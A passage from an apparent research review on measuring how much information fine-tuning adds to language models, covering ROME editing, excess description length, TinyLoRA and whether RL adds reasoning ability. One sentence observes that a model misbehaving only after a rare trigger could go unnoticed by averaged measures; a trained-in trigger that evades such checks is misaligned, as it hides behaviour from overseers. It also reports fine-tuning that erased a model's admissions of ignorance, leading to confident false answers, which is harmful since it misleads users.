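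When Pletenev and colleagues mixed in ten already known facts for every new one, the adapter learned only 48% of the 3,000 new facts. The known facts shouldn't take up any space in the adapter, and the researchers attribute the drop to slower learning. This again suggests that training limited the adapter long before storage did.

The same adapters changed how the model behaved on other questions. Before training, it declined to answer 15% of them, with replies such as "I couldn't find any information". Training on a single new fact cut the number of refusals from 3,189 to 758, and training on ten cut it to zero. Some of the models trained on ten facts also began giving the same answer, the French town of Alençon, to many unrelated questions. Pletenev and colleagues set out to add knowledge, but the same adapters, with no change in rank or parameter count, also changed the model's disposition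 to admit that it doesn't know.

### A new fact from one rank-one change

Those adapters changed 96 matrices at once, but *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) shows that changing just one can install a new fact. Its method, rank-one model editing (ROME), is the clearest counterexample to the idea that a low-rank change can only bring out what a model already has.

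ROME treats a feed-forward matrix $W$ as a lookup table. The incoming vector is a key that identifies a subject, such as the Space Needle, and the outgoing vector is a value that carries what the model associates with it. To make the model place the Space Needle in Paris, the method works as follows:

1. Run the model on several short texts that end in "Space Needle" and average the vectors that enter the matrix at that point. This gives the key $k_*$.
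2. Search for an output vector $v_*$ that makes the model complete the sentence with "Paris", while keeping its general idea of what the Space Needle is.
3. Change the matrix so that $k_*$ produces $v_*$, and other keys produce nearly what they did before.

The last step has an exact solution:

$$\hat{W} = W + \Lambda \,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k_*}$$

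The matrix $C$ summarizes which keys are common in ordinary text, and using its inverse keeps the change from disturbing them. The added term is a column times a row, the same form as a rank-1 adapter. The row detects the Space Needle, and the column writes the difference between the new association and the old one.

Meng and colleagues tested the ROME editing method on GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, using 7,500 false statements from their own CounterFact dataset. Before editing, the model gave the false answer a higher probability than the true one in 22% of cases. After editing, it did so in 100% of cases, and in 96.4% when they rephrased the prompt. For similar subjects whose answers should not have changed, it gave the true answer the higher probability 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before editing.

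The model could also build on the new fact. After an edit changed the physicist Pierre Curie's field to medicine, it described him as the inventor of the first vaccine. But each edit works in only one direction. After an edit storing that the Space Needle is in a certain city, it takes a second edit to store that the city's landmark is the Space Needle. ROME also handles only one fact at a time.

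ROME's edit can be small because GPT-2 XL already knew about Curie, medicine and vaccines. CounterFact has 749 possible answers, so picking one takes less than 10 bits. The rank-one change to GPT-2 XL contains 8,000 numbers, which is far more room than it needs. Installing the link between Curie and medicine still counts as teaching under the definition used here, because the link was false and the unedited model gave it a low probability. This holds even though most of the link's consequences draw on older knowledge, as they did with Pangolin.

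ROME is consistent with the premise that a small update carries little information, but it shows that a little information can be enough to add a new fact. It can also be enough to change a model's persona. If a base model can speak as a thousand different personas, picking one takes 10 bits, about as many as picking an answer in CounterFact. A parameter budget limits how much new information an update can add, but we can't tell from the budget whether that information is a fact, part of a skill or a choice of persona.

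## Measuring the information that training adds

Most of an adapter's capacity may go unused, as it did when Tan and colleagues trained one on addition. Researchers have therefore tried to count the bits that training adds instead of the parameters it can change.

The compressed size of a finished adapter doesn't measure how much information training added. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) reports compressed lengths for several adapter designs on Llama Guard 3 1B, a small model that screens text for harmful content. At 2 bits per parameter, an ordinary rank-4 LoRA adapter came to 1,974,975 bits, while one of the more compact designs came to 1,691. This thousandfold gap on the same model reflects the adapter designs more than what the adapters learned.

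Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026) describe the same problem for whole models in *Requential Coding*. A network that starts with billions of random weights can't learn much from a handful of examples. But its weights will usually be neither sparse nor low-rank after training, so compressing them saves little space. The alternative is to measure how much of the training data the model can predict after training that it couldn't predict before.

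### Excess description length

Donoway and colleagues turn this idea into a measure called excess description length (EDL). They explain it with two people, Alice and Bob, who have identical copies of a model, the same training recipe and the same list of questions. Only Alice has the answers. She wants Bob to end up with her fine-tuned model, but sending billions of weights would be expensive, so she sends the answers instead:

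1. Alice encodes the first answer by arithmetic coding, at a cost of $-\log_2 p$ bits, where $p$ is the model's probability for it.
2. Bob decodes it with his identical copy.
3. Both train their copies on that answer, so the copies stay identical.
4. They repeat this for every answer. After that, both can make further passes through the data without sending anything.

The number of bits Alice sends is the sum of the model's losses, where each loss comes from the moment just before the model trains on that example:

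$$\text{MDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta_{i-1}; x_i, y_i)$$

Here $x_i$ is a question, $y_i$ its answer and $\theta_{i-1}$ the weights after the first $i-1$ examples. MDL stands for minimum description length.

Some of these bits teach the model nothing it can use again. If answers are partly unpredictable, even the finished model needs some bits for each new one. EDL subtracts that remainder, using the final model's average loss on test examples it has not trained on:

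$$\text{EDL} = \text{MDL} - n \cdot L_{\text{test}}(\theta^*)$$

Suppose four examples take 3, 1, 0.5 and 0.5 bits to encode, and the final test loss is 0.4 bits. Alice sends 5 bits, and the finished model would still need 4 × 0.4 = 1.6 bits for four new examples, so EDL is 3.4 bits. A second model trains on 1,000 examples averaging 1.9 bits each and ends with the same test loss, so its EDL is 1,900 − 400 = 1,500 bits. The two models end up equally good at the task, but the second absorbed over 400 times as much information during training.

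The larger number of examples doesn't cause this difference by itself. If the first model had trained on 996 more examples at 0.4 bits each, each would have added 0.4 − 0.4 = 0 bits, and the total would still be 3.4 bits.

The subtraction matters especially for changes of persona, because rude replies vary so much that each takes many bits to encode, even with a thoroughly rude chatbot. Suppose a reply takes 100 bits to encode with the finished chatbot, and that during training the first three replies take 150, 130 and 110 bits and the rest take 100. Alice's transmission keeps growing by 100 bits per reply, but EDL stops at 50 + 30 + 10 = 90 bits. For the price list in the earlier example, EDL would be about 6,600 bits, provided the test covers the same prices. If the test covers other products with unrelated prices, EDL is about zero, however well the model has memorized the list. So EDL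 can distinguish the rude chatbot from the price-list chatbot, but only if the test covers what the model learned in training. It can't distinguish a persona from a hidden skill, because a few examples may be enough to bring out either.

### Four simple cases

Donoway and colleagues work through several toy models to show when EDL should be large or small. In the first, the labels are random, so the training set doesn't help predict the test set. With $k$ equally likely labels, encoding an unseen label takes $\log_2 k$ bits both before and after training, so EDL is zero even if the model memorizes every training label. EDL therefore excludes the memorized data that Tan and colleagues set out to measure.

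That result assumes that the model assigns equal probability to the possible labels before training, which Qwen2.5-0.5B did not do. When Tan and colleagues trained it on more random text than it could memorize, the number of bits needed to encode unseen random sequences still fell from 1,068 to about 840, because the adapter had learned the overall statistics of random tokens. This pattern is general but trivial, and learning it would add to EDL.

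At the other extreme, a single example can show which kind of answer the user wants. Asked "What is 2 + 2?", a model might reply "4", "a simple addition problem" or "2 × 2", depending on the rule it follows. Suppose a model assigns equal probability to eight such rules, which is $\log_2 8 = 3$ bits of uncertainty. If the example's answer is one that only one rule predicts, the answer had a probability of 1/8 and takes 3 bits to encode. This identifies the rule, and the model can apply it to every later question.

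The example works even with a yes-or-no answer. An unlikely "yes" carries 3 bits here, but a "no" would have carried only 0.19 bits and left seven rules possible, so the average is 0.54 bits. Donoway and colleagues overstate this when they write that a label's mutual information with the rule can exceed the label's own entropy. A yes-or-no answer never supplies more than one bit on average. Their point about elicitation still holds, because a few well-chosen or longer answers can pick out one skill from a large repertoire.

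Teaching takes more examples when a skill has many parts. Suppose a task involves $K$ concepts that come up equally often, the model learns each from one example, and knowing a concept saves $\Delta$ bits whenever it comes up. Early examples are surprising but barely improve the test loss, since the test mostly concerns concepts the model has not met. With $n$ examples and $u = n/K$, the expected value is

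$$\text{EDL} \approx K\Delta\left[1 - (1+u)e^{-u}\right]$$

The table applies this formula to 100 concepts worth 3 bits each. The last column shows a model that needs only one example to choose the right rule, also worth 3 bits.

| Training examples | EDL, 100 concepts | EDL per example, 100 concepts | EDL per example, one rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 0.14 | 0.30 |
| 50 | 27 | 0.54 | 0.06 |
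| 179 | 160 | 0.90 | 0.02 |
| 500 | 288 | 0.58 | 0.006 |
| 1,000 | 300 | 0.30 | 0.003 |

When the model has many concepts to learn, EDL per example rises until the model has seen about five sixths of them and then falls, but it falls from the start when the model only has to choose one rule. Donoway and colleagues propose the first pattern as the signature of teaching and the second as the signature of elicitation.

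Learning the answer format can make a new capability look like elicitation. A model that is learning arithmetic may first learn that every reply begins with "The answer is", which takes few examples and lowers the loss quickly. EDL per example can therefore fall at first, as it does in elicitation, and rise only once the model begins to learn arithmetic. An experimenter with a small dataset would see only the fall and wrongly conclude that the model could already do arithmetic. Donoway and colleagues recommend measuring the loss only on the answer itself, or teaching the format beforehand.

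EDL can miss changes in rare behaviors because it averages over examples. If training saves 5 bits on one input in a thousand, the average saving is only 0.005 bits per example. A model that misbehaves only after a rare trigger could therefore have an EDL near zero despite an important change, unless the experimenter fills the test set with triggers.

### Changing what the model knows

*Bits That Count* tests these predictions on Llama 3 models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, Qwen2.5 models of 1.5 to 14 billion, and TinyStories-1B. The tasks include arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions, instruction following and multi-step reasoning. In elicitation, EDL per token fell steadily as the dataset grew, while in teaching it rose at first. In many elicitation cases, a few bits from a single example were enough for the model to reach a large share of its maximum performance.

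A pattern like this could also appear if the elicitation tasks were easier. To address this, the experimenters kept the task the same and changed what the model knew. In one case, they taught a model multiplication in operator notation before measuring the task. The task then had the signature of elicitation instead of teaching, and the information it required fell by a factor of roughly 10 to 100. This is the best evidence that the signature depends on what the model already knows. They also shuffled the labels as a check, and EDL fell almost to zero.

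None of these tasks is a change of persona, though instruction following comes close. The intervention also used a skill that the model had just learned from a clean set of exercises. A disposition that a model picked up from scattered pretraining text might be harder to bring out, and so might take more bits.

The same work lets us check whether the number of trained parameters is a good proxy for information. Donoway and colleagues report how much EDL an adapter can absorb per trained parameter before it does clearly worse than full fine-tuning. In teaching, the limit was above 1 bit, not far from the roughly 2 bits that adapters store when trained on random text. In elicitation, it was only about 0.01 to 0.1 bits. The adapter therefore seems to reach its storage capacity in teaching, but something else seems to limit it well before that point in elicitation. Donoway and colleagues leave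 the reason open.

Parameter counts therefore distinguish elicitation from teaching less clearly than bit counts do. Suppose a skill takes 100 bits to elicit in one model and 100,000 bits to teach to another. Elicitation needs 1,000 to 10,000 parameters at 0.01 to 0.1 bits per parameter, while teaching needs 100,000 at 1 bit per parameter. The information differs by a factor of 1,000, but the adapters differ in size only by a factor of 10 to 100. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports recovering 95% of a performance gap by training thousands to tens of thousands of randomly chosen parameters. If these behave like adapters, they may have held between ten and a few thousand bits.

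### One number per training run

EDL describes a particular training run, so a different training method can give a different value for the same model and data. Suppose the learning rate in the earlier example were so low that the four examples took 3, 2.5, 2 and 1.5 bits to encode. If further passes through the data eventually brought the test loss down to the same 0.4, EDL would be 9 − 1.6 = 7.4 bits instead of 3.4. Anyone comparing two models has to train both in the same way, and the method may still suit one model better than the other. Donoway and colleagues developed the measure only for supervised fine-tuning, and write that reinforcement learning would need more work.

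EDL is also not the length of any real message. Bob needs all 5 bits to rebuild the model, not just 3.4, and he already has the questions. If Alice chose the questions cleverly, the total doesn't include the information in that choice. Qiu and colleagues discuss a close variant of EDL that subtracts the final loss on the training data instead of the test data, and they call this variant a non-rigorous estimate.

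*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much learnable structure a dataset contains for an observer with limited computing power. Its quick estimate is the area under the loss curve above the final loss, much like EDL. Its more rigorous estimate adds up the disagreement between a teacher model and a student model over the course of training. Qiu and colleagues turned that disagreement into a working code. The student generates possible training examples, the teacher picks one, and the code records only the choice. When the two models agree, recording the choice takes almost no bits, even if the example is long and unpredictable. So far they have used the code mostly to study how models learn text and images from scratch. Until someone applies it to fine-tuning, comparisons between EDL values are more trustworthy than the values themselves.

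### The shortest program for a task

A measure of one training run can't show how little information would have been enough. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, start from that question. They define a task $T$ by its inputs and a rule for scoring answers, and then fix a target score $\delta$. The task's complexity is the length of the shortest program that reaches the target:

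$$C(T_\delta) = \min_P \{\text{len}(P) : \text{score}_T(P) \ge \delta\}$$

They also define a conditional version, $C(T_\delta \mid \theta)$, in which the program can read the weights $\theta$ of a language model without adding them to its length. A program that solves school math problems from scratch has to handle English, plan the steps and do the arithmetic. If it can use a language model, it may need only a prompt. The difference between the two complexities is the information the model contains about the task.

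No algorithm can find the shortest program in general, so Vergara-Browne and colleagues look for short ones, and each success gives an upper bound. They count the Python script and any file it loads, but not standard software libraries. They build their programs in three ways:

- **Data.** The program contains compressed training examples, which it decompresses and uses to fine-tune the model.
- **Adapters.** The program contains trained LoRA weights at 16 bits each, or fewer in a variant that also learns how precisely to store them.
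- **Prompts.** The program contains compressed examples, with or without an explanation of the task, and places them before each question.

All three start from the base versions of SmolLM3 3B, Olmo3-7B and Olmo3-32B, open models whose developers also published the training data. Without adaptation, these models scored between 2.6% and 29.6% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. A 4,358-bit program raised Olmo3-32B's score to 72.2%. If this was a prompt program, as most of the shortest ones were, the script for the prompt methods took up 3,704 of those bits and the prompt added only about 650. In English-to-French translation, a 3,992-bit program raised Olmo3-7B's score from 22.63 to 34.43 on BLEU, which measures overlap with reference translations.

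Olmo3-32B reached 78.4% on GSM8K with a program of about 1.2 million bits, about 275 times as long as the program for a score six points lower. The bit count therefore depends on the target score at least as strongly as intrinsic dimension does.

Prompts gave the shortest useful programs, compressed data did best at middle lengths, and adapters were the longest but reached the highest scores. Adapters are an inefficient way to record what training added, since compressed examples that would produce a similar change may take far fewer bits. But Vergara-Browne and colleagues did not try adapters as small as the 13-parameter one, so shorter adapter programs may exist.

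Their figures for SmolLM3 show how loose an upper bound can be. On GSM8K, the base model reached its best score only with a program of about 50 billion bits, roughly the size of its three billion weights at 16 bits each. But the compressed training set for that task takes only about 30 million bits. If the training run can be repeated exactly, a program that contains the data and retrains the model should reach the same score at less than a thousandth of the length. Vergara-Browne and colleagues use the same reasoning to argue that even a fine-tuning update compressed to 1 bit per parameter greatly overstates the information that fine-tuning added, since the data is so much smaller than the update.

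### Before and after post-training

Vergara-Browne and colleagues repeated the search on models from different stages of training. With random weights, Olmo3-7B never scored above 1.1% on GSM8K. The pretrained version reached 67.6% with a program of about 5 million bits, or 625 kilobytes. After post-training, programs longer than about 10,000 bits scored hardly any better than shorter ones. Post-training also raised the best scores, from 58.4% to 82.8% for SmolLM3.

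They interpret this as post-training making what the model learned in pretraining easier to access. The numbers are also compatible with post-training teaching the model something new. If a good score took 5 million bits before post-training and at most 10,000 after it, post-training may have added the missing bits to the weights. Five million bits is tiny compared with the 24 terabytes of text in Olmo3-7B's pretraining, but it can hold a lot of new material. The true requirement before post-training could be much smaller, since 5 million is only an upper bound.

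Part of the drop has a more ordinary explanation. The post-training data for both SmolLM3 and Olmo3 included training material for GSM8K and for IFEval, the instruction-following test in the same experiments. A model already trained for a test needs little further training to do well on it. Vergara-Browne and colleagues acknowledge this and added translation and a task on logical relations between sentences as a check, but the figures above come from an affected benchmark.

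### The superficial alignment hypothesis

These experiments bear on the superficial alignment hypothesis, which Zhou and colleagues proposed in *LIMA* (2023) after they turned a pretrained model into a capable instruction follower with only 1,000 examples. The hypothesis is that a model gains almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and that alignment (here meaning post-training in general) mainly teaches it which format to use with people.

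Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, consider the hypothesis an oversimplification at best. They fine-tuned Llama and Mistral base models on increasing numbers of examples and found that scores in math, coding, instruction following and multi-step questions kept rising along a power law. They also had GPT-4o sort the wrong answers by type of error. Formatting errors had mostly levelled off after 100 examples, while reasoning errors kept falling.

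In one comparison that separates style from skill, they fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on the 1,000 LIMA examples, which teach a general chatbot manner, and separately on 1,000 math problems. The chatbot version answered 14.7% of GSM8K questions correctly and the math version 46.5%. But when GPT-4o judged their answers side by side, it preferred the chatbot's in 84.4% of cases and the math model's in 0.24%. The same number of examples had mostly changed the model's manner in one case and its accuracy in the other, and neither that number nor the judge's preference would have shown which had changed.

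Another test used 100 news events from after the model's cutoff date, so the knowledge could not have come from pretraining. After fine-tuning on the events, the base model answered 65% of direct questions, but only 37% of questions that needed another step, such as naming the father of the year's most streamed artist. A model that had practiced multi-step questions without any recent news before this fine-tuning scored 81% and 55%. Fine-tuning on the events plainly taught the model new facts. The practice is harder to classify, because it may have taught the model to combine facts or only made it do so more often. Scores that rise with the number of training examples are compatible with both explanations, since an example can carry a fraction of a bit or hundreds of bits.

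Vergara-Browne and colleagues reply that critics and supporters are thinking of different target scores. Olmo3-32B can reach 72.2% on GSM8K with a few thousand bits and still need an unknown, perhaps very large, amount of information to reach the best possible score. They therefore restate the hypothesis to say that, for many tasks that would be complex without the model, a program of at most $b$ bits can use the model to score at least $\delta$.

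This removes much of the disagreement, but it also makes the hypothesis hard to refute. Vergara-Browne and colleagues see no principled way to choose $b$ and $\delta$, so they report whole curves and let readers decide how many bits count as superficial. For example, a reader who picks 5,000 bits can call math superficial for Olmo3-32B at 70% but not, on the evidence so far, at 78%.

The restated hypothesis also requires that the task be complex without the model. This is very hard to measure, because it would mean searching for the shortest program that does math or follows instructions from scratch. The runs with random weights are a rough substitute. On GSM8K they support the assumption, since no run with a random-weight Olmo3-7B scored above 1.1%. On IFEval, the same untrained network reached 26.6%, presumably because meaningless text can easily satisfy some of the instructions, such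 as avoiding commas.

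## Reasoning gains from very small updates

Morris and colleagues raised a model's score on the GSM8K math problems from 76% to 91% by training 13 parameters, which suggests that small updates can do more than change a model's persona.

### How TinyLoRA works

Their method, TinyLoRA, begins with the singular value decomposition of a frozen weight matrix. This splits the matrix into pairs of an input direction and an output direction, ranked by how strongly the matrix connects them. TinyLoRA keeps the top $r$ pairs and puts a small mixing matrix $M$ between their two sides:

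$$M = v_1P_1 + v_2P_2 + \dots + v_uP_u, \qquad W' = W + U\Sigma M V^{\top}$$

The columns of $V$ and $U$ are the input and output directions, and $\Sigma$ holds their strengths. Each $P_i$ is an $r \times r$ matrix of random numbers, which the experimenters draw once and freeze. Training adjusts only the $u$ numbers $v_1, \dots, v_u$. In the main experiments $r$ was 2, so the adapter handles an incoming vector as follows:

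1. Measure how far the vector points along the matrix's two strongest input directions, which gives two numbers.
2. Mix those two numbers using $M$, the weighted sum of random matrices.
3. Scale the results and write them along the two strongest output directions.

Training therefore controls only the mixing in the second step. Matrices can share the same $v$, so 13 parameters can cover all 196 large matrices in Qwen2.5-7B, or about one parameter for every 15 matrices.

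### The results and their baselines

Morris and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on GSM8K using either supervised fine-tuning (SFT) or reinforcement learning (RL). In SFT, the model learned to predict example answers. In RL, it wrote several answers to each question, and training made the correct ones more likely.

| Trained parameters | Score after RL | Score after SFT |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 76% |
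| 13 | 91% | 83% |
| 120 | 95% | 84% |

With RL, even a single parameter added about 4 points. SFT needed updates 100 to 1,000 times as large to reach the same scores.

In a second experiment, they trained with RL on 8,523 harder problems and tested on six benchmarks. The last three benchmarks in the table below contain competition problems, and Minerva Math contains university-level science problems. All figures are percentages.

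| Benchmark | Untrained | 13 parameters | 196 parameters | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 88.2 | 91.8 | 92.2 | 91.7 |
| MATH-500 | 64.6 | 74.6 | 76.6 | 78.2 |
| Minerva Math | 25.7 | 27.1 | 37.1 | 38.6 |
| OlympiadBench | 30.1 | 36.3 | 38.8 | 40.4 |
| AIME 2024 | 3.3 | 16.0 | 16.7 | 20.0 |
| AMC 2023 | 30.0 | 54.5 | 57.5 | 62.5 |
| Average | 40.3 | 50.1 | 53.2 | 55.2 |

On average, 13 parameters recovered 66% of the gain from full fine-tuning, and 196 recovered 87%. On Minerva Math, 13 parameters recovered only 11%.

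The untrained model scored 76% on GSM8K in the first experiment and 88.2% in the second. A final score of about 91% is therefore a gain of 15 points in the first experiment but less than 4 in the second.

The second baseline may also come from a different model than the TinyLoRA results. Morris and colleagues took the untrained and full fine-tuning scores from *SimpleRL-Zoo* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which reports them for the base model Qwen2.5-7B. The table in the TinyLoRA paper labels them Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Either the label is wrong for every row, or the table compares the base model before training with the Instruct model after training.

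This matters because the Instruct model was already good at these problems. Alibaba's *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) reports that it scored 91.6% on GSM8K and 75.5% on MATH, the larger benchmark from which MATH-500 takes its problems. Those scores are about as high as the scores after training 13 parameters. Scores depend on the prompt and on how the grader finds the answer, so the 76% baseline may be accurate for its setup. But in that case, much of the 15-point gain could be performance that the Instruct model already shows under a better prompt.

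Llama 3 models generally needed about ten times as many trained parameters as Qwen models to perform equally well, and hardly improved with fewer than five. Among the Qwen2.5 models, larger ones needed fewer trained parameters in absolute terms to reach 95% of their best score. *Plasticity vs. Rigidity*, by Khan, Tafveez and Bhatti, reports a matching result for models of up to 1.5 billion parameters, in which rank-8 adapters failed to learn reasoning through RL while rank-256 adapters succeeded. However, the study limited training to less than 24 hours on one graphics processor, so the smaller adapters may have lacked training time rather than capacity.

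### Why reinforcement learning needs less room

Morris and colleagues explain the gap between RL and SFT by the information each method supplies. An example solution contains the correct reasoning, but also one writer's wording, layout and choice of steps. SFT rewards the model for predicting all of it, and nothing in the data marks which parts matter. In RL the model writes the solutions itself, and the only new information is whether each one was right. If the model is right with probability $p$, that reward carries on average

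$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits, which is never more than one.

This explains why RL wastes less of an adapter's space, but not why 13 parameters are enough. The GSM8K run went through 7,500 problems three times, sampling four answers to each problem on every pass, for 90,000 answers. A reward carries 0.80 bits when the model is right 76% of the time and 0.44 bits at 91%, so the run supplied roughly 40,000 to 70,000 bits, while the adapter file holds 208. Most of the rewards must have pushed the model in the same few directions, as one would expect if a small change of approach helped on most problems.

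The sparse reward may not be the main reason that small updates work. In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026) first trained a teacher model by RL with an ordinary rank-64 adapter. A student with a TinyLoRA adapter then wrote its own answers, and the teacher gave feedback on every token. This feedback supplies far more information than one reward per answer, yet on math the method achieved 10% higher rewards than training TinyLoRA directly by RL. SFT may do badly at this size because the model trains on answers it didn't write. Morris and colleagues caution that their SFT results might change if the model trained on its own outputs.

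Zhu and colleagues also extended the result from math to programming, general knowledge and database queries. Across all four domains, the students kept 84–97% of their teachers' accuracy. Because the adapters were so small, the researchers could prove a lower limit on the students' accuracy on new problems of the same kind, and in every domain that limit was above the base model's accuracy. They describe the result as giving the base model new capabilities. The proof rules out memorization of the training set, but a skill already latent in the base model would also generalize to new problems.

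### Planted secrets

Tan and colleagues compared SFT and RL on information that the model could not already have. They trained rank-4 adapters on a half-billion-parameter Qwen model to look up fields in made-up personnel records. Questions normally came with the record that answered them. Some, such as "What is the code of user80400?", came with no record and had a random two-digit code as the answer, so the model could get them right only by storing the code.

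Both methods reached 100% on ordinary questions. SFT stored 92% of the bits in the two-digit secrets and 60% of the bits in a set of eight-digit ones, while RL stored none of either. The adapter had 2.2 million parameters and the 18 two-digit secrets contain only about 120 bits, so a lack of capacity can't explain RL's failure to store them.

RL failed because the model almost never guessed the codes. The model had 1,536 attempts at each secret that appeared 64 times in the training data, and at most ten were correct. The number of bits needed to encode such a secret fell on average from 9.1 to 8.9, still above the 6.6 bits of a uniform guess among the possible codes. It fell further for secrets the model had guessed correctly more often. On three-digit addition, where the model already usually produced the right answer, RL did store about 57 bits specific to the training examples.

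When RL quickly improves a behavior, the model was probably already producing it some of the time, whatever the adapter's size. Over a longer run, RL could still teach a new ability in small steps, since each improvement lets the model sample answers it rarely produced before. A 208-bit adapter has little room to accumulate such steps, so its success is better evidence of a latent ability than RL's success alone.

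### What the update may have brought out

Morris and colleagues suggest that the knowledge was already in the model and only the style of its answers had to change. In particular, longer answers improve math scores, and a few parameters may be enough to make answers longer. In their runs, adapters with more parameters tended to produce longer answers and earn higher rewards.

Experiments with steering vectors support this explanation. A steering vector is a direction that experimenters add to a model's internal activations to change its behavior without training its weights. Balasubramanian, Lin and colleagues (2026) recorded a model's activations when a prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning and when it asked only for an answer. They took the difference, translated it into the activations of a larger or smaller model from the same family, and added it there. The steered model still received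 the prompt that asked only for an answer. These are its GSM8K scores:

| Model | Answer-only prompt | Same prompt, steered | Step-by-step prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-7B | 9.2% | 56.0% | 64.4% |
| Qwen1.5-14B | 16.0% | 74.4% | 77.3% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 5.8% | 9.5% | 13.3% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 3.0% | 60.1% | 66.6% |

Steering made the answers longer in every model tested. It helped greatly in models where a step-by-step prompt also helped, but very little in Gemma 2 2B, where neither method brought out much ability.

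Steering could also raise accuracy beyond what a step-by-step prompt achieved alone. A direction taken from the difference between the base and post-trained versions of Qwen3-4B raised Qwen3-14B-Base from 61.1% to 71.3% on a set of exam problems. This is higher than the post-trained 14B model's 67.8%, but the comparison is weak because the post-trained 4B model scored 75.6% on the same test.

Some of the gain can come from formatting alone. Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning*, tracked features inside a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model during RL on math. Features for arithmetic symbols, step breaks and answer delimiters became stronger, while those for the content of the problems became weaker. When the grader accepted only correct answers in the required format, RL raised accuracy from 5.0% to 17.5%. Adding the strengthened features to the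 original model as a steering vector raised it to 19.2%. Accuracy changed much less in both cases when the grader ignored formatting. Another 2,000 training steps raised accuracy without the format requirement from 30.0% to 40.8%, so longer training improved more than formatting.

Training may improve thinking models, which write long chains of reasoning before they answer, mainly by making them write less. *What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) compared 20 RL-trained models with the thinking models they started from. Under tight limits on answer length, 82% of the change in score came from whether the model finished before the limit. With longer limits, the original models closed most of the gap with the RL-trained ones.

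A less flattering explanation is that Qwen models saw the benchmark problems, or close variants of them, in pretraining. Morris and colleagues suggest this as a possible reason Qwen needs so few parameters, and cite work by Wu and colleagues on contaminated RL benchmarks. According to the *Qwen2.5 Technical Report*, Alibaba filtered out any training text that shared at least 13 tokens with a test item in the same order, if those tokens made up at least 60% of the shorter of the two. A reworded or translated problem could easily pass that filter.

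If the gains came from contamination, the small update would be bringing out a memory of particular problems instead of a general skill, but either would already have been in the model. Contamination also can't explain all gains from RL. Yang tested the 20 models on 276 recent contest problems, some newer than any of the models, and RL still made a larger share of finished answers correct.

### Whether reinforcement learning adds ability

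Researchers disagree about whether RL can take a model beyond what it could already do. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this by letting models try each problem many times. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$, the chance that at least one of $k$ independent attempts succeeds is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

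The RL-trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but their base models overtook them when given tens or hundreds. On Minerva Math, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its RL-trained version when each had 128 attempts.

A small example shows how both results can hold. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 2% of the time, and RL raises the first to 90% but lowers the second to zero. The average success rate on a single attempt rises from 2% to 45%, but the average chance of solving a problem at least once in 128 attempts falls from 92% to 50%.

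A model given many attempts can also reach the right answer by luck, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind the rarest successes. The base model solved 25 GSM8K problems in fewer than 5% of its attempts, and 24 of those problems had at least one solution with valid reasoning. They also found that distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's answers, could add reasoning patterns that RL did not.

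Zeng and colleagues found the opposite for Mistral-Small-24B. On two sets of competition problems, the RL-trained model stayed 13 to 30 points ahead of its base model at every number of attempts up to 128. Verification and backtracking appeared in almost none of its answers before RL and in about half afterward. The choice of model may explain part of the disagreement, since Yue and colleagues mostly tested Qwen2.5 models, which Zeng and colleagues found to show such behaviors before RL. The Mistral base model might also catch up with more than 128 attempts.

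Supporters of longer RL runs argue that they expand the set of problems a model can solve. Yang's 20 models include ProRL v2, which was trained with one such recipe. Problems that the original model finished but got wrong in all eight attempts contributed at most 2.1 percentage points to the gain on any of four physics and math sets, after Yang subtracted the reverse cases. Of 144 physics problems that only an RL-trained model had solved, 3.5% held up when Yang sampled more answers or read the solutions. At the answer length used in its training, ProRL v2's whole gain on physics came from finishing within the limit. But all 20 models began as thinking models, which had already learned long reasoning from other training, so RL may have had less to add.

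Repeated sampling also can't prove that an ability is absent. A model that gives the right answer 0.5% of the time has about an even chance of never giving it in 128 attempts. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) studied factual questions that a model never answered correctly in 128 samples. After RL, the model gave the correct answer as its first choice on 6–13% of them. The paper attributes this to knowledge that the model had but almost never expressed. That is plausible, but the same explanation could cover almost any gain, so it needs other evidence.

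Studies of the models' internals are also inconclusive. In small models trained on a simple logical domain, *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation* (2026) found that RL neither added nor removed information about concepts and only changed which features dominated. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) reports 13 reasoning features that were inactive early in training and became active later, and interprets this as RL building them from scratch. However, a feature can exist but be inactive because the model never uses it, so this is weaker evidence that RL created something new than a new ability would be.

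These results suggest that short RL runs on math mostly make existing abilities more reliable, and that longer runs can add new ones. The models had at most 32 billion parameters, so much larger runs may behave differently. Small adapters can reproduce much of the effect of ordinary RL runs. In *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026), a rank-32 adapter trained on just 100 problems to imitate an RL-trained model matched that model's accuracy on GSM8K and MATH-500. An adapter of that size can store a lot of information, so the small number of problems is better evidence than the adapter's rank that the base model already had the ability.

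### Latent skills and personas

A 13-parameter adapter holds 208 bits, too few to encode the language, planning and arithmetic that GSM8K requires. For an update this small, size alone is enough to conclude that nearly everything behind the improved score was already in the model, whether as general skill, memories of similar problems or a habit of writing out solutions.

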